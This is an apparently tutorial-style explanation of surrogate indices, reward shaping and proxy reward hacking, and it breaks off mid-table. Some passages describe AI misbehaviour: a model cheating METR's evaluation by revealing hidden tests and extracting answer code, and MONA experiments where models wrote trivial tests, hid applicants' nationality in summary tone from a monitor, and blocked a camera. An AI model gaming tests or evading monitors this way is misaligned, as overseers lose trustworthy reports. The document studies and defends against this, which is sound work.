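In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves an early measure that usually predicts the outcome, but makes the outcome worse. The standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) of the late 1980s. Heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats have a higher risk of sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. Two of the drugs in the trial, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, but patients taking them died more often than patients taking a placebo.

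This can happen when the treatment affects the outcome without going through the measure. A heart drug can reduce the number of extra beats and also trigger a fatal rhythm. In the wholesaler's case, the emergency purchases might annoy its regular suppliers into raising their prices later in the year, which would cost $400 per restaurant. The guarantee would then lose $160 a year, but the index would still be +$240.

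An early measure can also mislead when it and the outcome share a hidden cause. Damaged heart muscle can cause both extra heartbeats and death, and suppressing the extra beats does not repair the muscle. If this were the only problem, the drugs would not have changed the number of deaths, so the extra deaths in CAST suggest that the drugs also did harm that the measure didn't capture.

A hidden cause can nevertheless reverse the sign without any bypass. Suppose a promotion persuades restaurants to stock up early. Let U be how busy a restaurant is and V be chance variation in its early orders, independent of U and with the same variance. In hundreds of dollars,

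```
early orders   S = U + V + 10 if the restaurant gets the promotion
annual profit  Y = 3U − S
```

Busier restaurants (those with higher U) order more early and bring in more profit over the year. But an order that a restaurant only brings forward replaces a more profitable one later, so raising early orders by 1 lowers annual profit by 1. The older records contain no promotions, and in them half of any difference in early orders comes from U on average. Each unit of U adds 3 to annual profit when early orders are held fixed, so an extra unit of early orders predicts 3 × ½ − 1 = 0.5 more profit. The promotion raises early orders by 10, so the index estimates its effect as +5, while the true effect is −10.

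The promotion affects profit only through early orders, but surrogacy still fails because, when two restaurants have the same early orders, the one that got the promotion would probably have been less busy without it.

### Learning the index from past experiments

Past experiments can separate the effect of early orders from that of U. An *instrument* is something that changes the early measure at random and affects the outcome only through it. An earlier randomised offer that raised early orders by 4 would also have lowered annual profit by 4. Comparing the effects of many such offers gives a slope of −1, and therefore the correct forecast of −10 for the promotion. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) and *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) develop this approach.

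The comparison can fail when the experiments have small effects. If the treated group happens to contain busier restaurants, the estimated effects on early orders and annual profit will both be too high. These errors follow the slope of +0.5 from the older records. When the variance of the errors in early orders equals the variance of the true effects on early orders, the estimated slope is −0.25, halfway between +0.5 and the true slope of −1. When the error variance is more than twice the variance of the true effects, the estimated slope is positive.

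*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies used by online platforms. One is to split each experiment's customers randomly into two halves, then measure the effect on early orders in one half and on profit in the other. The errors in the two measurements are then unrelated, so they no longer pull the slope toward +0.5, although noise in the early measure still pulls it toward zero unless the analyst corrects for it. An index learned only from experiments also needs at least as many long experiments as it has components, and many organisations have too few.

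If past offers also affected profit in ways other than through early orders, the slope is correct only when those other effects are unrelated to the offers' effects on early orders. Even a correct slope doesn't measure any effect a new treatment has on profit other than through early orders.

### The proximal surrogate index

Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, deal with the hidden cause by using two rough signs of it, as in the proximal method for demand. One sign, C, must be available in both data sets, while the other, Z, is needed only in the older records. The index is a bridge function h that satisfies

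```
average of h(C, S, X) given Z, S and X  =  average of Y given Z, S and X
```

in the older records. The estimated effect is the difference in the average of h between the treated and control groups. The method assumes that the treatment has no bypassing effect, which would be impossible to detect when no data set contains both treatment and outcome.

Hung and Chen tested it on Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. They randomly split a randomised trial into two parts, then hid the late outcome in one and the treatment in the other. The early measurements were earnings and employment in years 2 and 3, and the outcome was weekly earnings in year 4. They used whether a person had a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was their mother tongue as signs of hidden ability.

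| Method | Effect on weekly earnings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial with the actual outcome | $15.30 | $5.49 |
| Standard surrogate index | $7.05 | $3.70 |
| Standard index with the two signs as ordinary controls | $7.30 | $3.69 |
| Proximal surrogate index | $16.43 | $7.92 |

Hung and Chen's explanation is that trainees give up early earnings to gain skills, whereas in the records low early earnings are also a sign of low ability. The proximal estimate is close to the trial's, but its 95 percent interval, about $1 to $32, also includes the standard index's estimate. The data also fit another explanation, in which training builds skills that raise year-4 earnings without first showing up in earnings in years 2 and 3. The method assumes there is no such bypassing effect.

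### What online platforms have learned

Sigerson and colleagues base their report on a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that effects rarely change sign between a short experiment and a long one. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95 percent of cases. The participants also found it hard to predict a metric's later value better than by using its early value, such as activity in the first week.

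The participants mostly judged a measure by whether it led to the same decision as the late outcome, which may explain the apparent conflict with GAIN and the *Globe*, where early values did badly. The early GAIN figures exaggerated the benefit but had the right sign. The *Globe* experiment involved a price cut, and the report lists pricing among the cases where sign reversals are more common.

Early effects have also reversed over time for changes to content quality and for aggressive charging in games. Facebook turned off some quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active on most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When Facebook sent fewer, more relevant notifications, time spent on the site fell at first but was higher than in the control group a year later.

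Participants expected indices built from ordinary records to be biased, because people with more free time are more active both now and later. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, methods based on such records were often biased and sometimes got the sign of the effect wrong. Two organisations still found that these indices usually led to the same launch decisions as the long-term outcome. Participants also warned that the indices' narrow confidence intervals don't account for the bias, and that managers distrust an index when nobody can explain why it moved.

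These are practitioners' judgements, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time. Companies usually stop clearly harmful experiments early, so the long experiments contain few examples of harm on which to test an index. The report recommends running at least a few long experiments and prefers indices learned from experiments to those learned from ordinary records.

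### Value functions as surrogate indices

A value function does the same job inside a reinforcement learner, because the temporal-difference target r + γ·V(s′) stands in for the full return. The assumptions correspond closely:

| Surrogate index | Value function |
|---|---|
| Early measurements | The next reward and the next situation |
| Older records with late outcomes | Earlier rollouts |
| Surrogacy | The next situation includes everything through which the action affects later rewards |
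| Comparability | The environment and the later policy are the same as when the learner fitted V |

Surrogacy fails for a critic with no information about the restaurants' goodwill, which is why such a critic assigned no blame to the short order in week 1.

The comparison also exposes a limit of the index when a treatment continues. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, show that a surrogate index estimates the effect of a treatment that stops when the early measurements end. Suppose a restaurant account brings in $100 a month and 5 percent of accounts leave each month. Free delivery costs $5 a month per account and reduces departures to 4 percent. Without discounting, the expected total profit from an account is

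```
never free delivery:        100 / 0.05         = 2,000
free for one month only:    95 + 0.96 × 2,000  = 2,015
always free delivery:       95 / 0.04          = 2,375
```

An index based on whether accounts remain after one month gives +$15, but permanent free delivery is worth +$375. Tran and colleagues estimate the permanent effect from a short experiment by learning a Q function, as in fitted Q evaluation. They assume the treatment continues and apply the one-month changes repeatedly. Their method needs no older records, but the recorded situation must contain everything relevant to the future, and the treatment's effects on what happens next must stay the same over time.

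### Optimising a policy against the index

An index that works for evaluating one treatment can fail once a policy selects treatments that raise it. In an example from Athey and colleagues, the older records come from informative advertisements, where clicks are correlated with purchases because interested people click. A clickbait advertisement also gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would probably reduce the resulting error. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described a similar case, in which activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60 until someone raises day 7 activity by sending a notification every seven days.

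A reinforcement learner normally refits its value function as the policy changes, so that new returns can correct false predictions. With annual outcomes, the correction arrives a year late and may be incomplete. Suppose the wholesaler gives the stocking-up promotion to every restaurant and refits its index on the results. The refit lowers the predicted profit by 15 at every level of early orders, but the slope is still +0.5 because busy restaurants still order more and bring in more profit. If a bigger promotion added another 10 to early orders, the index would again predict a profit increase of 5, and profit would again fall by 10.

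Leaving some restaurants out at random would reveal the loss, but only after a year. Yang and colleagues kept some random variation in their second *Globe* experiment, which covered about 95,000 subscribers. They found some evidence that the relationship between subscribers' characteristics and revenue had changed since the first experiment. Because of this, and because the two experiments shared only one offer, they used only the second experiment's data to choose the next policy.

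## Adding intermediate rewards and what optimisation does to them

An early measurement can also serve as an extra reward during the task. Randløv and Alstrøm tried this with a simulated bicycle in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). The agent had to keep its balance and ride to a goal, and it received a reward for getting closer. It learned to ride in circles, because it earned a reward when riding toward the goal and received no penalty when riding away. OpenAI later described an agent in a racing game that also went around in circles instead of finishing the race.

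Circling can earn a higher discounted return than riding to the goal. Suppose the bicycle starts 100 metres from the goal and covers 10 metres per step. The agent gets 50 for reaching the goal. It also gets 10 for each step toward the goal and nothing for a step away. With γ at 0.99, riding straight to the goal has a discounted return of about 141. A circle that passes 90, 80 and 90 metres from the goal before returning to 100 earns only 20 per lap before discounting, but circling forever has a discounted return of about 505.

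### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that cannot cause this. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds the following reward to each step from s to s′:

```
F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

Over a rollout of T steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first and the last:

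```
F(s_0, s_1) + γ·F(s_1, s_2) + γ²·F(s_2, s_3) + …
  = [γ·Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [γ²·Φ(s_2) − γ·Φ(s_1)] + [γ³·Φ(s_3) − γ²·Φ(s_2)] + …
  = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)
```

If the potential is 0 wherever a rollout ends, the first term disappears. It also disappears in a rollout that never ends, as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Only −Φ(s_0) remains, which depends on the starting situation but not on the agent's actions. Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

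If the bicycle's potential is minus its distance to the goal, the four steps of the circle now earn 10.9, 10.8, −9.1 and −9.0. With discounting, one lap adds 3.94 and circling forever adds 100, the same as riding straight to the goal.

| Extra reward | Circling forever | Riding to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 46 |
| 10 for each step closer | 505 | 141 |
| Change in potential | 100 | 146 |

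Suppose the wholesaler's potential is the estimated value of its restaurant accounts. If the simulator stops on day 90 without setting the final potential to 0, the buyer receives a permanent bonus for the accounts it still has. The wholesaler may want that, but it is a different goal from maximising the quarter's profit.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward of another form can make a worse policy look best in some environment unless the designer knows more about how the environment behaves. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that even with certain kinds of this knowledge, no other form avoids this risk.

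### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem holds for every potential, including useless ones. The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, though a designer who knew that function would not need to train anything. With that potential, the learner only has to compare immediate rewards, as with exact predictions in RUDDER.

The theorem also applies only to finished policies, not to how they are learned. Adding potential-based rewards affects a temporal-difference learner in the same way as starting its predicted action values at the potential instead of at 0. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, while a bad one makes the learner explore in the wrong places until experience corrects its predictions. In a test on a simulated humanoid learning to run, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that these rewards sped up learning only marginally, though their size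 mattered less than that of ordinary shaping rewards.

Undiscounted shaping has no effect in plain GRPO because it adds the same −Φ(s_0) to every rollout in the group, and subtracting the group's average removes it. Shaping can help only methods that give different credit to different steps.

Designers now often use a learned estimate of progress as the potential. *Event2Reward* (2026) trains a model to predict how much of a robot's task is complete, freezes it, and adds

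```
β · [γ · (next progress) − (current progress)]
```

to the robot's ordinary reward, where β sets the size. The estimate should fall when the robot drops something it had already picked up, since otherwise the robot gets no penalty for losing progress. Some methods skip the training and ask a general vision-language model how complete the task looks. A survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), regards such scores as a rough prior and not as a calibrated measure of progress.

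### Progressive point matching

A potential that returns to 0 adds the same total to a failed rollout as to a successful one. But on very hard tasks, where every rollout fails, a designer may want to give partial solutions a higher total reward than hopeless ones. *ProgRM* (2025), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, estimates progress by matching each run against a recipe of key steps, so a failed run still gets credit for the steps it completed.

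*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for mathematics. A language model breaks a reference solution into a list of intermediate results, ending with the final answer. The policy attempts the problem, and a second model counts how many of the listed results the attempt has reached by the end of each quarter of its token limit. The reward for a quarter is the increase in that count. If an attempt has reached 4, 7, 8 and 8 of ten listed results by the end of successive quarters, its rewards are 4, 3, 1 and 0.

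A plain count is biased against shorter solutions. The attempt above fails with a total of 8, while an attempt that solved the problem using only two of the listed intermediate results would total only 3. Fu and colleagues correct this with *shortcutting*, which counts a result as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it. Since every listed result is a step toward the final answer, a correct answer earns all ten points by any route.

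The rewards add up to the final count, which is at most ten and equals ten only if the attempt reaches the answer. So if some policy always reaches the answer, the same policies are best under the count and under a reward for correct answers alone.

The condition in that last sentence is strong. Suppose one policy solves the problem half the time and otherwise earns no points, while another always reaches eight intermediate results but never the answer. The first averages 5 points and the second 8, so if these are the only policies the model can learn, training favours the one that never succeeds. Potential-based shaping would avoid this problem, but it would give failed attempts no lasting credit.

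The training also does not fully match the proof. For the competition-style problems, a language model decided which results make others redundant, and the prompt printed in the paper instructs it not to let a final answer replace specific derivations. A correct answer reached by an unusual route may therefore earn less than the full count.

### What the theory and the experiments show

Fu and colleagues measure the quality of a training signal by dividing the average gradient by its standard deviation. Squaring this gives the kind of ratio that Hung and colleagues use, so halving the unsquared ratio means four times as many rollouts are needed. Fu and colleagues model a task with n intermediate results. Once the policy has reached the results that a given result depends on, it reaches that result with probability p.

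| Reward | Signal-to-noise ratio as n grows |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | Shrinks exponentially, as p^(n/2) |
| Total count, same credit for the whole rollout | Typically shrinks as 1/√n |
| Count for each turn, independent subproblems | Grows as √n |
| Count for each turn, each step dependent on the last | Stays about constant |

With p at 0.8 and 24 results, only one rollout in 212 reaches the answer, so an outcome reward rarely has anything to reinforce.

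Part of the advantage in the last row arises because the estimate in the theorem credits each turn only with the result reached in that turn. In a long chain with p at 0.8, success at the first step leads to five results on average, including its own, but the first turn gets credit for one. This resembles GAE at λ = 0 with a critic that does not predict later results. Leaving out later results lowers the noise but underrates early decisions. In most of their experiments, Fu and colleagues also add the outcome reward to every segment, which gives early segments some credit for the final answer.

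They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on synthetic word problems that need 8, 16 or 24 operations. The success rates after 400 million training tokens were:

| Training reward | 8 operations | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical correctness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Point matching, whole rollout | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
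| Point matching, each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Segment rewards helped a lot on the long problems but made little difference on the short ones. Rewarding logical correctness did badly throughout, perhaps because a step can be correct without helping to solve the problem. The gain from segment rewards at 24 operations almost vanished when Fu and colleagues dropped the outcome reward (6.3 percent) or divided the advantages by their standard deviation (7.1 percent).

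Results on real competition problems were mixed. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with point matching solved 53.5 percent of the 2025 AIME problems in a single attempt, compared with 56.0 percent after GRPO with outcome rewards. On HMMT, another contest, it solved 37.9 percent, compared with 35.4 percent after GRPO. Each contest has about 30 problems, so each difference is less than one problem.

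The benefit was clearest on 382 problems that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts. With GRPO, the model had almost no successes to learn from and did not improve. Point matching with a training limit of 4,096 tokens raised the success rate at 16,384 tokens from 0.4 to 3.5 percent, while the best competing method, which shows the model the start of a reference solution, reached 1.2 percent. Point matching without shortcutting reached 2.1 percent. With a training limit of 8,192 tokens, shortcutting made no clear difference (3.9 percent with it and 4.1 percent without).

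The theorem does not cover these gains, because the model could not finish the problems within 4,096 tokens and could at best collect intermediate results. With a limit of 8,192 tokens it could occasionally finish, and Fu and colleagues found that it learned to guess early and stop.

The wholesaler could not copy the method directly, because it has no reference solution for a good quarter. Its progress can also be reversed. A restaurant the buyer has won over in week 3 can leave in week 8, whereas a mathematical result stays proved.

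### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

Suppose the wholesaler rewards its buyer for complete deliveries, because the profit from each day's purchases becomes known only at the end of the quarter. The old buyer used three purchasing routines:

| Routine | Share of days | Complete deliveries | Eventual profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose stock checks | 49% | 85% | $400 |
| Careful stock checks | 49% | 91% | $500 |
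| Fill every gap at any price | 2% | 95% | $200 |

A learner that maximises deliveries will fill every gap at any price, and profit will fall from an average of $445 to $200, even though deliveries look like a reasonable proxy for profit in these records, where the two have a correlation of 0.59. If the new buyer is partway through this change and divides its days evenly between the careful and any-price routines, the correlation in its own records is −1. In the surrogate paradox, a single treatment causes a similar reversal.

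*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a *base policy*. A reward is a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Under this definition, a reward unrelated to the goal is not a proxy, and a policy that improves on the base policy is not hacking, even if it falls short of ideal.

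In their traffic example, self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. When people drive, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. Self-driving cars trained to raise average speed learned to block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely but drivers on the ramps never got on.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on what happens to the true reward:

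```
(change in true reward) / σ_true  ≥  (1/r) · [ (change in proxy) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

χ² = average, over what the new policy does, of  [ new frequency / old frequency − 1 ]
```

Each σ is a standard deviation under the base policy. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how much more often the new policy does things that the old one rarely did. For the wholesaler, the formula gives:

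| New policy | Change in deliveries | χ² | Change in daily profit is at least | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful stock checks | +2.9 points | 1.04 | +$10 | +$55 |
| Always fill every gap | +6.9 points | 49 | −$350 | −$245 |

The wholesaler could calculate every column but the last from the old records. They guarantee that careful stock checks are an improvement, and they give no such guarantee for the routine with the best deliveries. The remedy is therefore to train on the proxy minus a penalty:

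```
maximise  (proxy reward) − λ · √χ²,   with  λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²)
```

A weaker correlation calls for a larger penalty. The usual penalty in training language models from human preferences is *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the same frequency ratio. It penalises a shift towards rare behaviour much less than χ² does. Moving from the old mixture to the any-price routine makes that routine 50 times as common, which adds 49 to χ² but only 3.9 to KL divergence.

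The formula includes how often the policy reaches each situation as well as what it does there, which matters when effects are delayed. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a program gave a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at each step. Its actions stayed close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a buyer that orders slightly too little every morning could lose its restaurants.

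They compared the penalties in five environments. Higher scores are better, and these are the results for four of them:

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic control | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
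| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run |

Training without a penalty did very badly in every task. The χ² penalty recovered most of the possible gain in the glucose task but little of it in the pandemic task. Each of the language model's conversations consists of a single response, so the two kinds of closeness are the same, and the difference between the penalties is small.

The table makes all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty size that did best on the true reward. A wholesaler still waiting for its profit figures could not choose the size that way. It would have to rely on the formula, which needs an estimate of r from past quarters. The penalty also discourages good ideas that the old buyer rarely tried, and the guarantee doesn't cover anything the old buyer never did.

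### How the loss grows with optimisation

The language-model test follows a design from 2022. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its judgements to serve as proxies. They then measured the true score as a policy moved away from its starting point. When the policy simply picked the best of several answers according to the proxy, the true score changed by

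```
d · (α − β·d)
```

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The score rises to a peak at d = α/(2β), then falls, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was d · (α − β·log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models tolerated more optimisation. A KL penalty gave a higher proxy score at a given distance but no measurable improvement in the true score, so it worked much like stopping early.

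Current models can exploit the test itself. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the length of tasks it could complete. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model revealed the hidden tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

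| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these estimates as robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest one roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Passing the tests is normally a good proxy for doing the task, but here the estimate changes by a factor of 24 or more depending on which passes count. The evaluation cannot show how the model learned to cheat, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often it cheats. But a training run that rewarded every pass would reinforce undetected cheating along with honest solutions.

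### Other remedies

A designer can combine several proxies. The wholesaler could reward complete deliveries and subtract the cost of purchases, which would immediately make the any-price routine unattractive. Combining proxies works when they fail in different situations. Averaging four proxies with independent errors of equal size halves the typical error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four reduces it by only 21 percent, and no number of proxies can reduce it by more than 29 percent. Optimisation then favours behaviour that all the proxies wrongly score highly. A second set of hidden tests would not have helped METR much if the model could reach it in the same way as the first.

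Another remedy is to recalibrate the proxy when the late outcomes arrive. Of the three remedies, only this one can reveal an error nobody anticipated. For example, the wholesaler's quarterly profit would expose the any-price routine even if nobody had thought to track purchase costs. But the correction comes late, and refitting can leave the wrong slope in place, as it did with the stocking-up promotion.

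The remedies therefore work better together. The wholesaler could limit how much the buyer's policy changes within a quarter, then use the profit figures to re-estimate r under the new policy and take that policy as the next base. It would have to keep some random variation in purchasing, because positivity fails if the buyer follows the same routine every day.

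## Rewarding the quality of a decision instead of its result

The early reward can be a judgment of the decision itself by someone who understands the business, rather than a measurement. The wholesaler's owner could rate each morning's order using only what the buyer knew that morning, so a later frost would not affect the rating. But raters, whether people or language models, also make errors, and which errors they make depends partly on whether they know the outcome.

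### Good decisions with bad results

Suppose a new supplier offers cheaper vegetables, and there is a 40 percent chance that it is reliable. Switching to it saves 600 over the quarter if it is reliable and loses 900 if it is not. A trial order costs 100 and reveals which is true. Switching at once loses 300 on average, while placing a trial order and switching only if it goes well gains 140. Yet when the supplier turns out to be reliable, the hasty buyer gains 600 and the careful one only 500. When it turns out to be unreliable, the losses have different explanations:

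| What the buyer did | Result | What needs correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Switched at once, knowing the odds | −900 | The choice |
| Switched at once because a trade guide wrongly listed the supplier as reliable | −900 | The information |
| Placed a trial order | −100 | Nothing |

The careless buyer and the misinformed one lose the same amount, so a rater can tell them apart only by finding out what each knew. This is easier with a language model than with a human buyer, because the transcript contains everything the model received from the environment, though not what it learned in training.

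*Outcome bias* occurs when a rater knows everything the decision-maker knew but still judges the decision by how it turned out. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8 percent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. Seven of the eight students who were asked whether outcomes should count said no, but those seven showed the bias too. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated this experiment with 692 people online and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

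In another experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let a fellow student choose between two decks of cards for them, with $20 for drawing a red card. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. The fellow student tried the unknown deck first to gather information. In one version, the student drew a black card, switched to the half-red deck and lost again. In another, the student drew a red card, switched anyway and won again.

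If every mix is equally likely, drawing a red card raises the chance of drawing red from that deck again to about two in three. The winner should therefore have stayed with the unknown deck, and the loser was right to switch. Starting with the unknown deck, then staying after a red card and switching otherwise, is worth an average of about $21.70 over two draws, compared with $20 for starting with the ordinary deck. But of the 29 students who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let that person decide and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

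Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence of a decision's quality. Baron and Hershey point out that when a judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision. A result can also improve later decisions by correcting the estimated odds. If the trade guide is often wrong, the buyer should learn to trust it less. REINFORCE also learns from results, but it relies on many rollouts to average out luck.

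### Training one step at a time

Over a long task, a policy can learn to take early steps that make reward hacking possible later. In week 1, for example, a buyer might propose a way of counting complete deliveries that makes its week 10 figures look good. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this *multi-step reward hacking* because the policy needs at least two steps to get the undeserved reward.

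Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains each action only on its own immediate reward and on an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later:

```
Ordinary training:  maximise the average of  r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …
MONA:               maximise the average of  r_t + approval(s_t, a_t)
```

The overseer gives approval without seeing what the action led to. A value function also substitutes for later rewards, but it is trained on them, so it would come to predict the benefits of a reward hack. Potential-based shaping would not help either, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, even if that policy is a hack.

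In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a language model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code, which earns a reward for passing those tests. Another model scores the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. Suppose the tests earn 0.1 whether they are varied or trivial, and the code passes 70 percent of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones. Without discounting, the rewards are:

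| | Varied tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Later reward for the code | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| What ordinary training maximises when the model writes the tests | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| What MONA maximises at that point | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Unlike ordinary training, MONA does not push the model toward trivial tests. It does not push the model toward varied tests either, so the variety has to come from what the model already tends to write.

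Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the current situation, reward and approval, but not later ones. It still has an incentive to make a bad action look good to the overseer. Single-step hacks also remain possible, such as writing code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. The proof does not completely rule out multi-step hacks either, since a policy may find one by accident if its first step earns approval.

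### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 programming problems and kept 500 others for evaluation, with ten runs for each method. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it already solved such problems too well to have much left to learn. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. This model earned more training reward than the MONA model but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

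The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The answers scored as correct always matched the applicant's nationality but matched cash flow only 70 percent of the time. The model earned 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is about what the MONA model scored.

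The model with ordinary training scored higher than the MONA model, although the monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When Farquhar and colleagues switched the nationalities, its score fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change. The penalty for mentioning nationality mattered little, because the model with ordinary training still hid the information in the tone of its summaries in one experiment that accidentally rewarded such mentions.

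In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to push in only one. It can earn a second point by first blocking the camera with a box. Agents trained to look many steps ahead learned to block the camera, and MONA agents did not. An agent that began by always blocking the camera stopped doing so after training with MONA.

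This last test makes the overseer's job look easy, because the researchers based the approval on a solution to the intended task that they had already computed. When they added noise to the approval, agents had to look further ahead to solve the task reliably, and doing so made them block the camera more often.

### Good ideas that the overseer does not recognise

An overseer also fails to approve good plans that it does not understand. Suppose paying a struggling supplier early costs 200 now and secures scarce stock worth 700 after a frost. If the owner sees no benefit and gives an approval of 0, MONA trains the buyer not to pay early, however many quarters the training runs. With ordinary training, the buyer could eventually discover the gain of 500. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder.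 They think such a move would have been difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

A policy trained with MONA can still do better than its overseer. If approval equals the future reward an expert would obtain after each action, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert. It chooses the best next step assuming the expert will take over afterwards. Early payment therefore gets approval only if the expert would know how to use the supplier's goodwill later.

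A designer can reduce this disadvantage by using a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market. However, Farquhar and colleagues point out that traders in a market could notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it scored well.

Hacking also returned when the researchers based approval on the loan decision that followed. They gave the summary to a fixed copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and used the resulting score as approval. The model in training learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to use nationality. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve monitoring before resorting to MONA. They proposed the method mainly for future systems whose plans people cannot evaluate.

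### Showing the rater a simulated outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, start from the opposite problem, in which the rater's forecast is the weak point. Developers often train chatbots on ratings that people give at the end of a conversation. If a shopping assistant claims that a television has a feature it lacks, the customer expects a good purchase and gives a high rating. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), simulates what the customer would buy and how the purchase would turn out, and only then asks for a rating. The two ratings estimate different averages:

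```
Immediate rating:   average benefit under what the rater believes after the conversation
Hindsight rating:   average benefit under outcomes drawn from the simulator
```

The assistant's advice still affects what the customer buys, but the simulator estimates how good the purchase was without access to the conversation. The assistant therefore cannot raise its rating by making the simulator too optimistic.

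Liang and colleagues tested this in an invented shop where only the assistant could see the full product details. A customer who bought nothing got a benefit of 0, and one whose purchase did not meet the stated requirement got −1. For a suitable purchase, the benefit was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the rater and the simulator. They used PPO to train the assistant, the much smaller Llama-2-7B.

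| Rating used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
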